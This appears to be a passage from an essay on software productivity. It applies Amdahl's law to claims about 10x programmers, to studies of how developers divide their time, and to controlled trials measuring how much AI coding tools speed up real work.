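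In another of Prechelt's data sets, the 90th percentile of hours taken is 3.7 times the median, which means that slow programmers take about four times as long as the median programmer. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) mistakenly concludes from this ratio that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, though the ratio is little help in estimating how fast the best programmers are.

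### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these tasks were short, and people did them alone from a clear specification. In Nichols's data, participants received the algorithms they had to implement. They didn't have to find out what a customer wanted, decide whether the program was worth writing, or wait for a colleague to approve it. Jørgensen says the productivity figures mostly omit design, communication with clients and coordination with other developers.

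However, the hours in Nichols's data cover planning, design, testing and the programmers' reviews of their own work as well as coding. A large gap between programmers on such a test may therefore apply to more of the working week than coding alone.

One of Jørgensen's data sets is closer to an ordinary project. Sixteen professional developers each built the same small web application, which took 41 hours on average and included system testing and some communication with the client. The ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 3.8, close to the average for all the tasks. The differences therefore persisted in longer work, although each developer still worked alone.

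In Prechelt's collection, working times varied especially little for reviewing. A reviewer can stop at almost any point, and some experiments recommended a reading speed, so Prechelt suspects that better reviewers mostly find more faults rather than finish sooner. If so, even a brilliant programmer may not get through a queue of reviews much faster than anyone else.

Data on delivered work are scarce, but some show large gaps. Jørgensen describes a study by Bryan that followed almost 200 programmers on one company's application over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as everyone else. One programmer completed 8.3%. Not everyone worked on the application full time, so these counts partly reflect how many hours people put in. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that teamwork always evens out differences in skill.

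### How much a tenfold coder finishes

A programmer who codes ten times as fast as the median but does everything else at the median speed finishes 1.37 times as much work, by Amdahl's law, in the example week of 40 hours with 12 hours of coding.

That calculation assumes that every other kind of work grows in step with output, which is too pessimistic for one exceptional programmer in an ordinary team. The weekly meeting doesn't get longer because one person finished more, and colleagues don't produce more code for that person to review. If coordination and reviewing stay at 13 hours a week, 27 hours remain for the programmer's own features. The median programmer finishes one unit of work in that time, while the tenfold coder, who needs 16.2 hours per unit, finishes 1.67.

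The table compares the two assumptions. The last three rows are for a programmer who is faster at design, coding and testing together, which the tests by Nichols and others would partly measure.

| Faster at | How many times faster | Finished work if all other hours grow with output | Finished work if meetings and reviewing stay at 13 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 2 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
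| Coding only | 4 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Coding only | 10 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Design, coding and testing | 2 | 1.43 | 1.80 |
| Design, coding and testing | 4 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Design, coding and testing | 10 | 2.17 | 5.00 |

Programmers can therefore differ greatly in measured skill but only modestly in delivered work, particularly if the skill is confined to coding. An O'Reilly commentary on AI and productivity rejects the idea of 10x programmers but accepts that some people are two or three times as productive as others. Under Amdahl's law, a person who finishes twice as much must speed up at least half of the week's work, and one who finishes three times as much must speed up at least two thirds. So if coding fills only 12 hours of the week, people who deliver two or three times as much as their colleagues must be better at more than coding.

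The fivefold figure in the last row means five times as much code to review, which takes colleagues 25 hours a week instead of 5. The extra 20 hours, half of one person's job, don't appear on the programmer's own timesheet. The programmer would also spend 15 of the 27 available hours on builds and waiting, up from 3. An individual's output can rise far above the Amdahl figure, but partly by using up other people's time.

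### When skill saves other people's work

Defenders of the 10x programmer can reply that this arithmetic treats skill too narrowly. Brikman (2013), in *the 10x developer is not myth*, argues that the best programmers avoid whole categories of problems. A good design for the saved basket might use a database the shop already runs, so nobody has to set up and maintain a new one. The timed tests would record little of that saving, because it comes months later and often in other people's work.

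Suppose a programmer codes ten times as fast and also writes code clean enough to halve debugging, review and build time per feature. The work in the example week then takes 21.2 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.89, even if all the remaining hours grow in proportion to output. At ordinary coding speed, the cleaner code would still give a speedup of 1.25, which is nearly as much as the tenfold increase in coding speed gives on its own. It also helps the reviewers.

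Sackman and colleagues found that programs for the same problem differed widely in length. For the algebra problem, the longest had 6,137 machine instructions and the shortest had 1,050, although both had to pass the same tests. The programmers used different languages, which probably widened the gap. Still, a shorter program for the same job usually leaves less for others to read and maintain.

Bad code has the opposite effect. In an article published by USENIX, a professor who had worked in industry recalls that the worst coders could continually take up the time of two or three colleagues just to fix their mistakes. Such a programmer's net contribution is negative however quickly they write, so a ratio between the best and worst programmers stops making sense. This is only a recollection, but it describes a real loss that experiments on programmers working alone can't measure.

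Choosing the right problem can matter even more. Communications of the ACM discusses a claim by Eustace, of Google, that some engineers are worth 300 times as much as others. It interprets the claim as being about value, which may come from business insight or specialist knowledge, rather than the amount of useful code. Amdahl's law does not limit the gain from such knowledge, just as it does not limit the gain from dropping useless features, but no controlled comparison supports the figure of 300.

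### An AI with the skill of the best engineer

In Jørgensen's data, a programmer at the 90th percentile is perhaps twice as fast as the median. An AI that only matched that programmer's coding speed would raise finished work by 18% to 29% in the example week. Coding agents can also write much faster than any person, so their speedup on coding tasks can be far higher than twofold. Most of that extra speed has little to do with matching the best engineer's skill.

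Giving the whole team such an AI also differs from hiring one exceptional person, because each member then has more of the others' code to review. If coordination is the only work that stays fixed, at 8 hours a week, a team that codes ten times as fast finishes 1.51 times as much per person, compared with 1.67 times for a single exceptional programmer. If the AI also speeds up design and testing tenfold, the team finishes 3.1 times as much per person and the individual 5 times. Stories about exceptional individuals are therefore likely to overstate what a team gains when every member gets the same coding ability.

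The gain could be larger if the AI also has the best engineer's judgement about design, defects and what to leave out. A high score on short, well-specified programming tasks is weak evidence of such judgement, for the same reason that debugging a maze program was in 1968. A better test would assign comparable features to an AI-assisted team and an ordinary team, then count the hours everyone spends on each feature, including review and later repairs.

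## Studies of where software time goes

Coding takes up 12 of the 40 hours in the example week, or 30%. Most published figures for real developers lie between about 11% and 43%, so an AI that only codes could speed up their work by at most a factor of 1.12 to 1.75. A few studies report 50% or more. Jobs differ, but much of the spread comes from how researchers collect the data and what they count as coding.

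### Diaries and observers

In *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994) used two methods to study an organisation where roughly 3,000 software developers built a switching system with more than 10 million lines of code. In one, 13 developers kept a daily diary for a year. For each hour, they recorded their task and whether they were working on it, waiting for something or doing other work. Although the project was mainly in its coding phase, tasks other than coding took up roughly half the time.

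A researcher also watched seven developers, five of whom kept diaries, for five days each. In one comparison, the developer's diary had a single entry for the whole day, high-level design, but the observer recorded 13 separate activities and only about five hours of design. Unplanned conversations took up about 75 minutes of a developer's day, usually in bursts of less than five minutes, and the diaries missed them. Diaries therefore tend to count interruptions as time spent on the main task. Perry and colleagues still thought diaries were good enough for broad categories. Diaries also take far less time than observation, since most diary keepers needed two or three minutes a day, whereas the observer spent over 300 hours on seven people.

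For *Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity* (2014), Meyer, Fritz and colleagues watched 11 developers at three companies for four hours each. Coding took 32.3% of that time and debugging 3.9%, according to a 2015 post about the study on the blog Never Work in Theory. The developers switched activities 47 times an hour on average. Four hours per person is a small sample and can easily miss a week of planning or a release.

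### Computer logs

For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues installed a monitoring program on the computers of 20 developers at four companies. It recorded the active program and window title every ten seconds, for an average of 11 working days per person. Coding, which includes reading and navigating code as well as editing it, took 21.0% of the time. Email took 14.5%, work-related web browsing 11.4%, planned meetings 6.5% and code review 1.3%.

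Logs don't depend on memory, but they miss whatever happens away from the keyboard. The developers were active at their computers for only 4.3 of the 8.4 hours between their first and last input of the day. The researchers used the developers' hourly self-reports to identify some of the gaps as meetings or breaks. They left the unexplained gaps out of the percentages, so time spent thinking about a design at a whiteboard isn't counted. Remote-desktop sessions whose purpose the researchers couldn't determine took up 12.0% of the counted time. If all of that was coding, coding's share rises from 21% to 33%.

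Logs also record which tool a person has open rather than what they are trying to do. The debugger accounted for 0.4% of the time in this study, while Microsoft developers in a survey reported spending 14% of their time fixing bugs. Both figures may be right, because people fix most bugs by reading and editing code, and logs count that as coding.

### Surveys of Microsoft developers

*Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019), the largest of these studies, collected 5,971 survey responses from professional developers at Microsoft. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (Russo, 2021) reproduces its breakdown of a typical workday. Coding took 17%, meetings 15%, bug fixing 14%, email 10%, testing 8%, breaks 8% and code review 5%. Eight smaller categories, including helping colleagues, specification and documentation, made up the remaining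 23%. On a Microsoft Research podcast in 2019, Thomas Zimmermann, who co-wrote *Today was a Good Day*, said developers spent 96 minutes coding on a good day and 66 minutes on a bad one.

Russo asked 192 software engineers who were working from home in April 2020 how they split their time among the same 15 categories. On average, they reported spending 18% of their time on coding, close to the Microsoft figure, but the standard deviation was 17 percentage points. An engineer one standard deviation above the average codes for 35% of the time and has a speedup ceiling of 1.54, while one who codes for 5% of the time has a ceiling of 1.05.

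The often-quoted figure that developers spend 11% of their time coding new features comes from a later Microsoft survey. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, invited 6,000 developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024 and received 484 complete responses, or 8%. Respondents reported the hours they had spent on 16 activities over the previous five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12%, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), writing tests, documentation, setting up development environments and security work were each counted separately. Microsoft was in a security push at the time, which may have reduced the hours spent on new features.

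The five shares add up to only 43%, so the other eleven activities would have to average more than 5% each, which is more than code review. That is odd, because the eleven include mentoring and giving technical presentations, which Kumar and colleagues list among the activities that took the least time. The five figures are probably medians, since the paper presents them alongside a box plot. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, and the median is lower than the average when a few people report very long hours. If they are medians, the average coding share in this survey was above 11%, and 1.12 is too low a ceiling on the speedup for the group as a whole.

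The evidence looks more consistent when coding time is measured in minutes. The log study found about 90 minutes of coding a day, and the 2019 survey found 66 to 96. Software.com's *Global Code Time Report*, which uses code-editor records from around 2021, has a median of 46 to 55 minutes a day. Before coding agents, a typical developer seems to have spent 45 to 100 minutes of an eight-hour day, or about 10% to 20%, on coding in the narrow sense.

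### What counts as coding

Even within a single survey, the share of time spent coding can nearly triple depending on which work counts as coding. The table uses the typical day from the 2019 Microsoft survey and adds one kind of work to the definition at a time.

| What counts as coding | Share of the day | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 17% | 1.20 |
| Also bug fixing | 31% | 1.45 |
| Also testing | 39% | 1.64 |
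| Also code review | 44% | 1.79 |
| Also specification and documentation | 48% | 1.92 |

The last row matches Zimmermann's remark that Microsoft engineers spend about half the day on development.

Several other estimates of the share of time spent coding come from companies that sell software tools. LogicStar's *Even Perfect Code Generation Leaves 80% of Engineering Untouched* (2026) lists 16% from the market researcher IDC, 32% from Sonar and 43% from Infragistics. LogicStar, which sells tools for checking code, attributes the spread from 11% to 43% almost entirely to definitions, because "coding" can mean only writing new code or can also include debugging, refactoring, testing and reading code.

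That explanation seems too simple for Sonar's figure, because the 32% covers only writing code, and Sonar counts maintenance (19%) and testing (12%) separately. The number of categories may also matter. Respondents who choose among 16 activities can report some work separately that they would count as coding on a shorter list. IDC used eight categories, according to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper about AI agents in software development.

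The same paper cites a study in which coding took more than 60% of working time when it included related activities such as debugging and refactoring. It also cites a study that observed 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. Much of that time is spent reading code, which some studies count as coding and others don't count at all.

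| Source of the figure | What it covers | Coding share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | New features only | 11% | 1.12 |
| IDC, cited by LogicStar | One of eight categories | 16% | 1.19 |
| Meyer and colleagues, Microsoft survey | Coding without bug fixing or testing | 17% | 1.20 |
| Meyer and colleagues, computer logs | Reading, navigating and editing code | 21% | 1.27 |
| Sonar, cited by LogicStar | Writing code, without maintenance or testing | 32% | 1.47 |
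| Infragistics, cited by LogicStar | Probably a broad definition | 43% | 1.75 |
| Perry and colleagues | Coding during a project's coding phase | about 50% | 2 |
| Study cited by *Knowledge Activation* | Coding with debugging and refactoring | over 60% | over 2.5 |

Each of these ceilings is valid when paired with a speedup measured on the same tasks. Suppose someone times developers on whole bug fixes, from reading the report to passing the tests, and finds that AI makes them three times as fast. Applying that factor only to the 11% for new features would understate the overall speedup, because it would leave out most of the work that AI sped up. Applying the speed at which an agent types code to the 60% would be an even worse mistake, because it would overstate the overall speedup.

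### Effort and elapsed time

All these shares describe the hours people put in, while Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* describes a project's schedule. He allowed a third of the schedule for planning, a sixth for coding and a quarter for each of two stages of testing. By that rule, instant coding would finish a project 1.2 times as fast. Halving the time for testing would help more, since it would save a quarter of the schedule instead of a sixth. Brooks based the rule on his experience in the 1960s and 1970s, so the closeness of its coding share to the later survey figures of 16% and 17% may be a coincidence.

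According to diaries from the switching-system project, developers worked on a given piece of software only 40% of the time they had it, so it took about 2.5 times as long as the work itself. The rest of the time they were waiting or, more often, working on another project that managers had moved them to. If coding took half of the working time, it took only a fifth of the elapsed time. Instant coding would then double the amount of software a developer could finish, but each piece would be finished only 1.25 times as fast.

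Most of the developers had two projects going at once, which Perry and colleagues interpret as the organisation's way of coping with delays. In the log study, developers often switched briefly from code to email, a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The study links these switches to waiting times and notes that people keep working while a build runs in the background. A survey of working hours is therefore a poor measure of how long builds and tests take, even when they hold up a release.

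Code review takes little working time, but waiting for it can delay a change much longer. In both Microsoft surveys, review took about 5% of working time, or two hours of a 40-hour week. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites an older figure of 6.4 hours a week, which would be 16%. LogicStar quotes 2026 figures from LinearB, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, covering 8.1 million pull requests at 4,800 organisations. A change took an average of seven days to complete, four of them in review. If AI made everything except review instantaneous, delivery would be only 1.75 times as fast.

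The seven-day average includes AI-written changes, which wait longer for a reviewer. Pull requests written without AI waited 201 minutes on average for a review to start. By the queueing formula, that is roughly the wait for a single reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and handles ten requests a day. But an average over thousands of organisations doesn't show how busy their reviewers were.

How long developers wait for builds and tests depends on the technology. The switching-system developers had to test on special equipment, so they called a laboratory to request free time, which came in blocks of four or eight hours. Writing the code in ten minutes would not have made the next slot available any sooner. Most web developers today can start a test run whenever they like, and a 30-minute pipeline counts as slow.

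### Why old shares make poor forecasts

The 11% and 17% figures from these studies don't by themselves establish a permanent limit on what AI can do for software engineering. LogicStar comes close to claiming such a limit when it assumes a figure of 20%, derives a speedup ceiling of 1.25, and presents the ceiling as a fact about "the shape of the work" rather than about current models.

The ceiling of 1.20 is correct for an AI that only writes code, but current agents do more than that. Suppose that, on the typical day in the 2019 survey, AI makes coding ten times as fast and doubles the speed of bug fixing and testing. The day's work then takes 73.7% of the original time, a speedup of 1.36.

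Surveys of users also suggest savings outside coding. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* reports that 68% of developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week, and that the increase since 2024 was especially large for non-coding tasks. If coding took 16% of a 40-hour week before AI, or 6.4 hours, faster coding alone could not save ten hours on the same work. Probably other tasks became faster too, people counted work they would never have done without AI, and they overestimated the savings.

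Old time-use data also leave out work that people used to put off, because they spent no time on it. Respondents to a survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describe much of their use of coding agents as work outside their usual tasks, such as changes to unfamiliar code, exploration, and jobs they would otherwise have deferred. The value of this work is a separate question, and some of it is presumably what METR's staff call "Cadillac tasks".

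AI also creates new tasks, because someone has to instruct the agent, check its output and correct it. If coding took 17% of the working day before AI and now goes ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1.18. If supervising the agent takes another 5% of that original day, the speedup falls to 1.11, unless the tenfold figure already accounts for supervision. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 67 respondents explained what had made them lose time. About half mentioned wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned the effort of checking it.

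The newest studies don't solve the problem because they no longer describe work without AI. Some of the developers in *Time Warp* were already using AI tools every day in the summer of 2024. If those tools had already shortened their coding time, 11% understates the accelerated share, just as 4% does in the example week after AI.

### Changes since AI tools spread

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second survey, 82% of the 101 respondents felt they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant, and only 2% felt they spent more. Time on testing and refactoring was also down, while design and debugging had hardly changed. Review was the only activity that took slightly more time than before.

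Among the 88 people with complete answers to both surveys, the balance of work shifted from designing, writing and refactoring towards reviewing, testing and debugging. The change was statistically significant for the two sets of tasks taken together, but not for any single task. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI and evaluating and correcting its output, a category that older time studies lack. The respondents answered only in terms of "more" or "less", so p can't be calculated from their answers. Nearly half of the second group lived in New Zealand, and the surveys mostly predate the spread of coding agents.

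Company records point to a smaller change. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified about 17 million work items from 500 firms that use Jira, a program for assigning and tracking tasks. They considered coding tasks exposed to AI if they needed little knowledge of the company. Before AI, these made up 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks. The share rose by one percentage point after a firm adopted GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two AI coding assistants. Chen and Stratton conclude that the tools increase demand for code instead of freeing engineers for strategy.

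However, these are counts of tasks, not hours. If coding tasks get faster and the mix of tasks stays the same, engineers spend less of their time on coding. A nearly constant mix also fits Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed one. If the exposed tasks had become 20% faster relative to the others, a shift from 54% to 55% would correspond to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2, close to the estimate of 0.25 in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. But the 20% is an assumption, and rounding alone could change the result a good deal. Coding agents, which Chen and Stratton did not study, may also have larger effects.

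The best data for 2026 are about who writes the code. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 professional developers estimated that in the previous month agents had written about 47% of their code, while they had written 38% with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand. The averages add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges. Only about 22% of developers let agents write more than 80% of their code, the level that Anthropic reports for its whole codebase. These shares of code don't measure how many hours developers saved.

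The evidence on hours is weaker. *The Maintenance Trap*, an article on the programmers' site DEV Community, reports that engineers in a 2026 survey by the security company Chainguard spent 16% of their week writing new code and building features. *Knowledge Activation* reports the same share from IDC for 2024 and from Atlassian for 2025. If the share has stayed at 16% while coding has become much faster, developers must be writing far more code. If coding had become ten times faster and developers still did the same amount of each kind of work, the share would have fallen to about 2%.

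But the three surveys covered different people and used different questions, so they don't establish a trend. Some respondents may also count the time they spend instructing an agent as writing code. In a late-2025 survey described in Stack Overflow's *Tell us what you really really do not want to spend time* (2025), writing code for new and existing software still took more time than any other coding-related task, although half of the respondents used AI tools daily.

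Other surveys suggest that some of the saved time goes to checking and fixing code. Sonar found in 2026 that developers still spent about 24% of their week on tedious or frustrating work, which now includes correcting unreliable AI-written code. In a survey by the software company Harness, 81% of developers reported spending more time on code review, according to ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*.

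The length of the working week may be changing too. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers who use AI release more software but also work longer hours. Time reported as percentages of a week doesn't show the longer hours. If a team finishes 20% more work but its members work 10% longer, the speedup per hour is 1.09.

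## Controlled experiments with AI coding tools

Surveys and computer logs can't establish how much faster AI makes developers, because heavy users may differ from everyone else in skill, employer or kind of work. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which developers use AI, or which tasks they use it on. With enough developers or tasks, the other differences average out, and the remaining gap in speed comes from the AI.

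Random assignment is easiest for short tasks that one person can finish alone, so most trials estimate s, the task speedup, but not p. A trial that times a developer on a bug fix doesn't count the time spent reviewing the fix, meeting to prioritize the bug, or waiting for the next release. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) similarly criticizes studies with assigned tasks for not showing whether developers get more done in their actual jobs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows code through to release, but it relies on records of developers' activity rather than an experiment.

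### The first trials

In 2022, GitHub Copilot was an autocompletion tool that suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone could see the twelve tests the program had to pass, and the fastest earned the most. In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took, which is a speedup of 2.26. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time is wide, from 21% to 89%.

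The task left out most of a software engineer's job. The instructions listed the correct response to each kind of request, and nobody had to read existing code or get a colleague's approval. In a later trial at Google, 96 engineers did a task that *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes as complex and enterprise-grade. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI saved 21% of the time in that trial, a speedup of about 1.27.

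*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pools experiments on 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 and 2023. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, where developers averaged 0.87 pull requests a week, a 26% increase is about one extra pull request every four or five weeks.

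The estimate is imprecise partly because many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up, and the company ended the experiment early when the control group asked for Copilot too. Pull requests can also vary in size. Becker and colleagues object that AI might lead people to split the same work into smaller ones, while Cui and colleagues expect each company's conventions to keep the size fairly stable.

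This figure covers whole working weeks, including meetings, so it should be compared with the overall speedup in Amdahl's law rather than with s. For an engineer who codes 30% of the time, an overall speedup of 1.26 requires coding to become 3.2 times as fast, which is more than Copilot achieved even on the toy server. At the 17% coding share in Microsoft's 2019 survey, even infinitely fast coding would not produce an overall speedup of 1.26. Perhaps pull requests got smaller, or Copilot also saved time on reading and searching. But a true effect of 10% or 15% would also fit the data and would need no such explanation.

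### METR's 2025 trial

METR's trial, which Becker and colleagues describe, tested 16 developers on open-source projects they knew extremely well, having worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

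Developers reported their own working time on each task, including corrections after a colleague's review. They defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting work into smaller pieces could not make AI look better.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would be long, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

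The raw difference in average times was larger, at 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate corrects for this. Other ways of calculating the effect gave similar slowdowns. But sixteen people is a small group, and they worked in conditions where one would expect AI to help least.

### Where the time went

METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. After dropping faulty recordings, they analysed 84 hours from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. They spent more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. On tasks with AI, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and about 9% reviewing and cleaning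 up its output.

These shares give a rough breakdown of a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Waiting accounts for about 5 of the 119 minutes and checking for about 11, which leaves 103. So even with instant answers that needed no checking, the developers would have taken about as long as they did without AI. Prompting, idle time and other work took up the time they saved on writing and reading.

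Checking took time because much of the output was unusable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and did it by hand. Three quarters of developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Corrections after a colleague's review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, though that difference could be due to chance.

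The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, though Becker and colleagues warn that comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive. One developer said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me" on specialised code they maintained. Another, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a set of changes) for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues list familiarity with the code as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The others are the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, and the developers' excessive optimism about when to use AI.

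Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience got faster with AI. However, a second developer later told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks reduces the experienced group's gain to roughly zero.

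### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

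METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

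A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold even a few tasks from it. For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, it saves 22% of the total. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 5%.

Agents also made time harder to record. If an agent works for 40 minutes while its user fixes something else, and then needs 20 minutes of attention, the task takes an hour but only 20 minutes of the user's effort. Developers told METR that such tasks were difficult to report. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

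METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models cause "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomly assigning AI to people instead of tasks, all of which have drawbacks. Fixed tasks would bring back some of the artificiality of the early trials. Randomly assigning developers to use AI for all their tasks or none would remove their reason to withhold particular tasks from the trial, but even more of them may refuse to take part.

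Amdahl's law requires the speedup on the work people did before AI, and even a trial without missing data would not measure exactly that. METR suspects that developers in both trials chose tasks between those they would have picked without AI and those they would pick with it.

### Trials with newer agents

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), one of the few trials with a 2026 agent, found a much larger effect. Participants tried to reproduce 20 papers in machine learning and social science by getting the original code to run and checking that it gave the published results. This work is closer to research engineering than writing a web server is. People using Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4 finished in less than half the time taken without an agent. The true speedup is probably higher, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit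 the three-hour limit unfinished, while every session with one finished.

On a related benchmark, the same agent working alone solved 92% to 97% of the tasks, depending on its settings. If the agent could do nearly the whole job, it is surprising that people using it were not even faster. Some of their remaining time presumably went to running the papers' code and checking the results, and a better agent would shorten those steps only a little.

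Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether a gain on one task carries over to the next. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game, randomly giving each student either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better overall, and it did worse than chatbot users whose first versions were equally good.

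Both groups had some AI help, and the model, GPT-4.1, was already old. In practice, a developer would use an agent for the extension too. But someone has to understand the code when the agent fails or a reviewer asks a question, and a trial that times only the first task doesn't measure that work.

Agents can still fail in unusual settings. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers* (2026) describes a robotics company's comparison of developers with and without an agent on six tasks. On the first day, those with the agent completed 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit and were no faster than their colleagues on any task. On one 30-minute task, the two developers without AI needed 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time. Each task had only two developers with the agent and two without, so differences between the developers could explain much of the result.

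### Context, checking and the size of the gain

The table converts the main results to speedups, where a figure below 1 is a slowdown.

| Trial | Kind of work | AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Toy program, full specification | Copilot, 2022 | 2.26 |
| Google's trial | Assigned enterprise-grade task | Three AI features | 1.27 |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work, counted in pull requests | Copilot, 2022–2023 | 1.26 |
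| Becker and colleagues | Own tasks in large, familiar projects | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 0.84 |
| METR, returning developers | Own tasks, some withheld | Tools of late 2025 | 1.22 |
| METR, new developers | Own tasks, some withheld | Tools of late 2025 | 1.04 |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Reproducing published results | Codex CLI, 2026 | about 2 or more |

The two largest gains came on self-contained tasks with a clear end point. The server had to pass twelve tests, and the papers' code had to produce known results. Gains were smaller or negative where people worked in large existing projects and had to satisfy a maintainer. These results are consistent with context and checking limiting the speedup, but the trials also differ in tools, people and measures. The comparison within METR's first trial is better evidence, because the same developers with the same tools lost more time on the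 tasks they knew best.

The penalty for context can shrink over time, however. The ten returning developers were in the group that AI had slowed down, but within about a year it was saving them an estimated 18% of their time, despite the withheld tasks. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, by a participant in the first trial, describes how much less guidance the models needed within months of that trial. The writer found a slowdown believable at the start of the year but much harder to believe later.

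METR timed all the work developers did on their own changes, which corresponds roughly to coding plus testing and debugging, or 20 of the 40 hours in the example week. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 2 on that half gives an overall speedup of 1.33. The returning developers' speedup of 1.22 gives 1.10 overall, and the slowdown to 0.84 times the original speed gives 0.91. These numbers include the time developers spend checking the AI's work, but not any extra time their colleagues need for review.

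### Felt and measured speed

Self-reports are the most common evidence on developer productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a Microsoft study. Surveys have tended to show larger gains from AI than field experiments, according to METR, but the comparison is rough because studies measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants. A single study typically uses only five of them.

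METR's first trial is the clearest case of overestimation. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast but were actually 0.84 times as fast. The freelancers in the Copilot trial instead underestimated their gain, putting it at 35%, well below the measured one. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also estimated 35% on average. In METR's trial, the developers' estimate changed little with experience, from 24% before to 20% after. People seem to report roughly what they expected from the tool.

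AI may also make work feel easier, which is a benefit, without making it shorter. Some developers in METR's study said that tasks took less effort with AI, while others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

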